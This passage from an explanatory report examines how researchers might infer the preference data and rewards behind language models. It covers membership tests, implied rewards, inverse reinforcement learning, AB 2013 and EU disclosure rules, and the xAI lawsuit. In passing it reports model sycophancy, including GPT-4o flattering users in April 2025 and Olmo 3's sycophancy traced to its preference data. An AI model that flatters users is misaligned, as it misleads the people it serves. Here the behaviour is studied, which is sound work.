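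A test with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. If a test flags 80% of training records and 10% of others, and only 1% of the records a researcher checks were in the training data, about 93% of the flagged records would be false alarms. The researcher would do better to test whether a whole public dataset, such as HH-RLHF, was used in training, by comparing thousands of its pairs with similar new ones. Averaging over that many pairs could reveal a difference even if the result for any single pair is unreliable.

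Membership tests could therefore help establish whether a developer used a known dataset, but they can't discover an unknown one, because the researcher has to supply the records. They also require the tuned model's probability for an exact answer, which researchers can compute from open weights but can't get through text-only access. The reference model is less of an obstacle, because it doesn't have to be the tuned model's own SFT version. When Feng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on Stack Exchange, the AUROC was 0.88 with the 3-billion-parameter version as the reference and 0.91 with the model's own SFT version.

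### Deriving a reward from probabilities

The same ratio of probabilities leads to the reward. The derivation starts, as it does for DPO, from the best possible tuned model for a given reward r. That model gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

p_tuned(y|x) = p_start(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p_start is the starting model's probability for the answer, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

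log p_tuned(y|x) = log p_start(y|x) + r(x,y) / β − log Z(x)

Moving the reward to one side and multiplying by β gives

r(x,y) = β log[p_tuned(y|x) / p_start(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) = β log Z(x). Because c(x) depends only on the prompt, it is the same for every answer to that prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. With β at 0.1, the rewards are

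- r(A) = 0.1 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + c = 0.047 + c
- r(B) = 0.1 × log(0.2 / 0.5) + c = −0.092 + c

Subtracting one from the other removes c and leaves a gap of about 0.14 in favour of A. A researcher with the weights of both models could do this calculation for any pair of answers, including ones that neither model is likely to write.

### Many rewards fit the same model

The calculation requires β, a training setting that doesn't appear in the model's outputs. The tuned model is the same in every row of the example, but the results vary widely with β. The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry formula.

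| β | Reward gap between A and B | Share of people who would prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 53.5% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |

Without knowing β, an outsider can't tell whether annotators strongly preferred A or training amplified an almost even split. The same uncertainty affects the experiments on word overuse.

The outputs don't reveal c(x) either. A researcher can estimate which of two answers to the same prompt earned a higher reward, but without c(x) they can't compare rewards across prompts, such as the reward for refusing a dangerous request and the reward for writing a good poem.

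The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible solution. If the developer had stopped early, when A had a probability of 0.7 and B had 0.3, the same calculation would give a gap of 0.085 instead of 0.14. Real training also has a limited number of examples and model parameters, so the error varies from prompt to prompt, and a researcher can't correct it by multiplying every result by the same number.

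Using the wrong starting model causes another error. The correct one is the version saved just before preference training, but most developers of open-weight models publish only the base and final versions. Suppose that SFT had already moved A from 0.5 to 0.7, and preference training then moved it to 0.8. The correct gap would be

0.1 × [log(0.8 / 0.7) − log(0.2 / 0.3)] ≈ 0.054

A researcher who started from the base model would still calculate 0.14 and attribute the effect of the example answers to the reward. Outsiders don't have even a base version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Repeated queries can't replace log-probabilities for long answers either, because a particular paragraph might not come up again in any practical number of queries.

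### The reward depends on wording

Even with both models and the right β, the calculated reward may not hold for responses that say the same thing in different words. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this implied reward with an ordinary reward model, which has a separate output for the score. They trained both on the same data from the same starting models.

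In a deliberately simple test, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed, in four wordings each. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time, nearly always ranking disagreement above agreement.

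Razin and colleagues trace the failure to how language models assign probabilities. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes others less likely, including its synonyms. An ordinary reward model instead calculates its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which reflects meaning more than exact wording.

Eight fixed wordings are far fewer than a real dataset contains, so the 2% figure is an extreme case. But when Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and then paraphrased or translated the test answers, the implied reward still tended to be less accurate than the ordinary one. The implied reward was at least as accurate on mathematics and code, which differed more from the training data. A researcher who calculates rewards from probabilities should therefore try several wordings of each answer before concluding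 that training favoured a particular idea.

Probabilities can also contain information that a model's answers do not. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network, where the correct route visited every point once and returned to the start. The reward implied by the model's probabilities picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model never wrote a correct route itself. Someone who saw only its answers would have concluded that it had learned nothing about the task.

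### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that could have produced the observed behaviour. Researchers first used it to study robots and other systems whose goals they could not observe directly. For language models, it usually needs only sampled answers, not their probabilities.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward could be recovered from two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They tuned the models with PPO to write less toxic text, using a reward model they had built so that they could check the result. They then trained a new reward to score non-toxic text from the tuned model above toxic text from the untuned one. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the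 larger.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers knew the hidden goal was to reduce toxicity and chose their examples accordingly, whereas an outsider studying a commercial model would have to guess which quality to look for. The accuracy figures also measure how well the recovered rewards detected toxicity, which is not quite the same as how closely they matched the original reward model. Both classified the sentences slightly better than the original did, so they can't have been exact copies.

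The method depends on the original tuning having worked. When Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to a 70-million-parameter model that RLHF had tuned poorly, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Tuning a new model with that recovered reward raised the probability of toxic text from 12.4%, before any RLHF, to 16.5%. Tuning with the reward recovered from the well-tuned model lowered it to 6.2%, similar to the 6.7% achieved with the original reward.

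Joselowitz and colleagues also showed in practice that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Their training produced a new version of the reward after each of 60 passes, and they compared eight versions that classified sentences about equally well. Some gave large penalties to toxic sentences, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic ones. They see this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the rewards. However, a researcher who wants to know what a company rewarded has no basis for choosing.

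Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a larger model and did not tell the method which quality to look for. They tuned Llama 2 7B separately with five known reward models. For each prompt, they mixed one answer from the tuned model with four from the starting model and trained a network to pick out the tuned model's answer. If R is the network's score for an answer, the probability that it picks answer i is

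exp(R_i) / [exp(R_0) + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_4)]

If all five scores are equal, the network has a 20% chance of picking the tuned model's answer. If it scores that answer two points above the rest, the chance is about 65%. Training raises this probability over many prompts, so the network learns to give high scores to whatever distinguishes the tuned model's answers. Ideally, its score equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt. The method therefore doesn't need log-probabilities, but it still can't recover β or c(x).

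The recovered reward put pairs of answers in the same order as the original reward model 83.8% to 87.8% of the time. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues write in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but in their detailed results only one of the five cases reached that level. The worst match was with ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives. Commercial developers also reward several qualities at once, so their rewards may be harder to recover than the average reward in these tests.

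Beigi and colleagues then tuned new copies of Llama 2 with the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to the originals' 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This close match in behaviour is only weak evidence that the recovered reward was right. When the researchers skipped the reward and used DPO to train the starting model towards the tuned model's answers, the match was even closer, at 49.6%.

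The recovered reward is more useful for finding possible faults. Beigi and colleagues broke it down into features and looked for those with unusually high scores on answers already known to be bad. In a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including elaboration, repetition and unnecessary caveats. But they had to supply examples of the fault in advance, and they estimate that the method needs about 100 to 500 of them. An outsider would also be unable to tell from the results whether annotators had liked long answers or the reward model had inferred their preferences incorrectly.

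For commercial models, the main obstacle is that outsiders can't access the model as it was before preference training. A researcher could collect thousands of Claude's answers but would have no answers from that earlier version to compare them with. Using another company's base model instead would produce a reward that mixed the effects of Anthropic's feedback with every other difference between the two models. Outsiders have both versions of OLMo and Tülu, but the preference data for those models is already public. Those models are most useful for checking the method, since researchers can test a recovered reward against the preference data.

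## Do disclosure laws and special access give researchers what they need?

Researchers can't recover the comparisons people made by studying a finished model, so those who need them depend on what the developer discloses. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, including data from post-training. The summaries from leading companies confirm little more than that people help train the models, which outsiders already knew. A developer can also let selected outsiders examine data that it doesn't publish, and this access could extend to individual comparisons.

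### What California's AB 2013 requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any person, company, or state or local agency that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. It covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law sets no minimum company size and has no general exemption for open-weight models. A university that fine-tuned Llama and offered the result to Californians would therefore probably have to publish a summary of its training data. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

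Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, and must do so again for each new system or substantial update. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, and any use of personal information or synthetic data.

The wording of California's AB 2013 is broad enough to include feedback data. In the text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), training includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning", and developers must describe "the types of labels used" in labelled datasets. The labels in preference data are the recorded choices, so a thorough summary would state that the developer used such choices, roughly how many it had, where they came from and when people made them.

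The summary must cover datasets used "in the development of" the generative system, and the reward model exists only to help develop that system. A developer would therefore find it hard to defend leaving out its comparisons on the grounds that they trained only a reward model, which generates no text.

Even a thorough summary would leave out much of what researchers need. The 12 topics don't include the instructions to annotators, how often annotators disagreed, or how the developer chose its prompts. The law doesn't require developers to publish any comparisons, and it doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. It also has no enforcement provision of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California to rely on its Unfair Competition Law instead.

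### What the companies published

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted statements when the law took effect. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, found that neither company named a specific dataset. The table shows how they covered five of the topics. The OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, and most of the Anthropic column comes from passages quoted by Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

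| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, unnamed partners, synthetic data, users, "human trainers and researchers" | Public web pages, unnamed third parties, data labelling services, users, internally generated data |
| Types of data or labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preference data, safety and adversarial data |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" for all its data | "Billions of tokens" for all its data |
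| Time of collection | From about 2018 onwards | Varies by model; labelling and user contributions continue |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

OpenAI doesn't mention comparisons, ratings or thumbs-up clicks, so readers can't tell whether its human trainers write example answers, judge the model's answers, or do both. OpenAI tells users they can opt out of training, but it doesn't say whether it uses their conversations as text to imitate, as prompts for reviewers, or as a source of ratings.

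The statement also covers all of OpenAI's systems, so researchers can't use it to tell how the data for one model differed from the data for the next. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a reward signal based on users' clicks. The statement's existing phrase about information that users provide would already cover that signal, so a researcher who checked the statement before and after such an update might find no change.

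Anthropic's statement is more useful because it lists human preference data as a separate type. According to another Anthropic notice, about model training, human reviewers evaluate several answers to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. But those four criteria don't show which answer a reviewer should prefer when the more helpful one is less safe, which researchers would need to know to explain Claude's refusals.

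Johnston considers Anthropic's document the longest and in many ways the most detailed of its kind, but he doubts that it meets the law's minimum requirements. He points out that its figure of "billions of tokens" is far too low, since Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Anthropic also refers readers to its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for the period of data collection, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. An AI detector classed the whole document as machine-written. Together with the gaps, this suggests to him that the company may not have investigated its own data to write the document, though machine-written text can still be accurate.

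xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, published its own statement on 30 December 2025. According to Popular AI, it too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

### The trade-secret and free-speech claims in *xAI v. Bonta*

The day before it published that statement, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. It argued that full compliance would require more than its brief statement and would expose its trade secrets.

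The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held since 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to PPC Land, xAI's complaint gives the example of OpenAI learning that xAI used an important dataset and then acquiring the same one.

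The example is convincing for an archive that anyone can license, but less so for preference data. If a competitor learned that xAI had bought a million comparisons, it still would not have them, and it would want judgements on its own model's answers anyway. But it could hire the same vendor, so the vendor's name would probably help it more than the number of comparisons would.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, distinguishes general facts from the details that let a competitor copy a method. For example, a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering rule. Hattingh also suggests that how a company divides data between pretraining and post-training might be a trade secret, and notes that AB 2013 doesn't require companies to disclose it. Because the law requires so little disclosure, it is easier to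 defend in court but less useful to researchers.

xAI's other main claim is that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
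- Under the more relaxed test that California prefers, the government can generally require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts.

xAI also argued that the law was too vague, because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset" and "data point".

### The March 2026 ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Reports differ on the date. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) dates the order to Thursday, which would mean 5 March. But the legal citation in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) gives 4 March, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported the order on the evening of 4 March.

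The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. But he found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI came closest to winning on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI product to use, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from information about its datasets. But he also found too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary, and he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning. To block the law at that stage, xAI had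 to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law. Three judges heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that they seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 was still in force, and its constitutionality was still undecided.

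The climate decision was probably the same court's 9 November ruling. According to Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), the court allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts from a company's own data. It found that requirements to report wider emissions and climate-related financial risks were probably unconstitutional, because they compel speech on politically charged subjects.

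If judges apply that distinction to AI, California could probably require a company to publish how many comparisons it used and what share of them people made. A law requiring a company to explain why it rewards certain answers about abortion or immigration would be much easier to challenge.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could also threaten the transparency rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concern severe risks from advanced AI. Even if the court upheld AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny, companies would have firmer grounds to sue over other disclosure laws.

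### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission, which began enforcing this part of the Act in August 2026, wrote a template for the summaries. According to the template's notes, the requirement covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it applies to feedback data.

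The form divides data by origin instead of by its role in training. It has sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and "other sources". No section is specifically for human judgements, so a company can list them under user data if customers made them or under other sources if contractors did. The form also doesn't require the company to state how much data came from each origin.

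OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how little this can produce. OpenAI dated the first version 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model reached the European market. Three sections could have described feedback data:

| Section | OpenAI's entry | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex may have been used, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs | Whether this includes ratings, or judgements by reviewers who read the conversations |
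| Synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family models generated data, as did specialised models | Whether any of these models judged answers as well as writing them |
| Other sources | OpenAI and its vendors created data, for example with experienced professionals | Whether the professionals compared answers, which vendors took part, and what instructions they gave |

In the user data section, OpenAI gave two seemingly contradictory answers, ticking "no" for data from interactions with the model itself and "yes" for data from its other products and services. GPT-5.2 could not have learned from its own users before its release, so OpenAI probably gathered the user conversations while ChatGPT was running earlier models. But the company says the summary also applies to later releases of the model, and those could have learned from people using GPT-5.2.

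The form's size ranges also don't show how much feedback data a developer used, or whether it used any. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. If it had used 2 million comparisons of about 1,000 tokens each, they would total 2 billion tokens, or at most 0.02% of the text. OpenAI could have used ten times as many comparisons, or none, and still ticked the same box.

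OpenAI was also vague about web data. The form requires a summary of the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI listed only kinds of site, such as patent archives and government resources. A more specific form would therefore not be enough unless the Commission also rejected incomplete answers.

### Knowing what is in a dataset, and why

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that stricter enforcement would not solve the whole problem, because a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why its makers included them, whose interests they considered, or how anyone could object. People build datasets through improvised decisions that affect later ones, but the documentation makes the process look tidy and inevitable. He thinks more detailed summaries of the current kind would still fail to hold companies to account.

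Orr's examples come mostly from web crawling, but his argument applies even more strongly to feedback data, where the meaning of a label depends on the annotators' instructions. A summary that listed only "human comparisons" would omit a change in what annotators were told to prioritize, like the one OpenAI made between training and evaluating InstructGPT.

Facts about the contents of training data are useful even without the developer's reasons, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. Blank and colleagues traced part of Olmo 3's sycophancy to its preference data because they knew which model had written each answer. They didn't need to know why the developers chose those models, and the developers had presumably not intended the result. A company's explanation of its choices can also be as vague as its list of sources, and outsiders can check it only against the data. To find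 out whether a model learned what its developer intended, researchers need both the developer's reasons and the data.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Companies publish some of their reasoning in documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have and explains many of the reasons behind them. Both documents reveal far more about the developers' aims than the statutory summaries do.

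Both documents also have a role in training. When OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as a guideline when creating data for RLHF. Anthropic has said Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. Those rankings are AI feedback, so the published constitution partly reveals the standard behind some of Anthropic's preference data.

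But neither document records any actual judgements. An annotator has to apply a general principle when choosing between two particular answers, usually with more detailed instructions, such as the leaked guides for OpenAI's Project Lily. Two annotators who had read the same principle about honesty and kindness could still choose different answers to someone who asks about a bad poem.

The documents are most useful for identifying when a model departs from a stated aim, as GPT-4o did when it flattered users in April 2025, but they can't show what caused the departure.

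### Access without publication

Researchers don't always need the data to be public. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that outside auditors should have much more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal workings and train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

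They base their argument on a review of existing techniques. Queries can miss faults that appear only with unusual prompts. An auditor with the weights can search for such prompts systematically, or fine-tune the model to expose abilities that training has suppressed. Information about how the model was developed can help auditors choose better tests and trace a problem to its source.

Feedback data belongs to the outside-the-box category. White-box access would let a researcher measure a model's sycophancy more thoroughly and, with the checkpoint from before preference training, estimate an implied reward. Under an agreement that provides the weights but not the training records, auditors would still not learn who made the comparisons, what instructions those people received or how often they disagreed.

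Casper and colleagues suggest limiting leaks through legal duties of confidentiality, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and software that lets auditors run tests without copying the model. The same safeguards could work for preference data. A researcher could write an analysis using a public dataset such as HH-RLHF. The developer could then run it on the private comparisons and check that the results contained no personal details before releasing them.

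Developers would have to release very little information for outsiders to analyse their feedback data. The main result of Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF was a set of 23 weights. If OpenAI allowed the same analysis of its own data, outsiders could learn whether its annotators tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs, without OpenAI releasing any conversations. To find out whether that preference caused a model's sycophancy, researchers would need to alter the comparisons and train the model again, so developers would have to give them more time and computing power.

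Secure access, unlike publication, would require a researcher to trust that the developer had supplied all the data it used for the model. With the model's weights, the researcher could run a membership test such as PREMIA, which might confirm that the supplied preference pairs were used for DPO. The test barely works after reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the researcher would then need training logs or a sworn statement.

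### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training, test checkpoints that outsiders never see, and ask the people who wrote the annotators' instructions what the instructions meant.

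The pledges came from concern about how fast AI is advancing, not about feedback data. Evaluators could do most of the work of judging whether a new model is dangerous without looking at the preference comparisons. To help researchers answer the questions in this field, the terms would have to give evaluators access to the comparisons, instructions and reward scores as well as the model, and allow them to publish what they found.

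### Developers' objections

Companies have reason to resist even confidential access, since each additional person who sees the data could leak it, and a competitor might learn what kind of data to collect. xAI argued in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals in this way. These risks are real, but developers already accept similar ones when it suits them. Hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily, so a few vetted researchers would add little to the number of people with access.

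Hattingh, who is generally sceptical of xAI's case, concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest without giving the information to everyone. That would protect trade secrets better than AB 2013 does. But outsiders would then depend on a regulator's willingness to investigate and report, and a regulator would probably care less about why a chatbot praises bad poems than about illegal content or severe risks.

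Privacy is a harder problem, because users who agreed to let a company improve its models with their conversations did not necessarily agree to let academics study them. A developer could ask for that consent separately, or limit researchers to comparisons with prompts written by paid workers.

Confidentiality can also undermine the research. If the developer chooses the researchers, pays them or can veto their publications, other people have little reason to trust the results. Casper and colleagues point to similar conflicts of interest in other kinds of auditing. A fairer arrangement would let an independent body select the projects and let the developer remove personal details and genuine trade secrets, but not unwelcome findings.

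Courts can force a company to disclose more than it wants to. Johnston notes that litigation exposed Anthropic's use of pirated book collections, including Books3 and LibGen, which its AB 2013 statement doesn't specifically mention. But parties to a lawsuit can normally demand only material relevant to their dispute. Authors suing over pirated books have little reason to ask for preference comparisons, and a court may keep whatever it obtains confidential.

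### What each measure would reveal about feedback data

| Measure | That it exists | Source | Annotators' instructions | Statistics | Individual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 as written | Yes, through the types of labels | Sources or owners | No | Approximate number and dates | No |
| AB 2013 statements so far | Explicitly for Anthropic; only hinted at by OpenAI | Broad groups, such as "human trainers" | No | Only totals for all training data | No |
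| EU summary for GPT-5.2 | Only hinted at | Named OpenAI products and unnamed vendors | No | Only a range for all text | No |
| Model Spec and constitution | Partly, where the developer explains their use in training | No | General aims, but not the working instructions | No | No |
| Weights and internal workings | No | No | No | No | Rarely, if the model memorised them |
| Secure research access to the data | Yes | Yes, if the developer kept it | Yes, if the agreement includes them | Yes | Yes, but only inside the secure system |
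| Embedded evaluators | Probably | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |
| Lawsuits | If relevant to the dispute | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | Possibly, but often under confidentiality |
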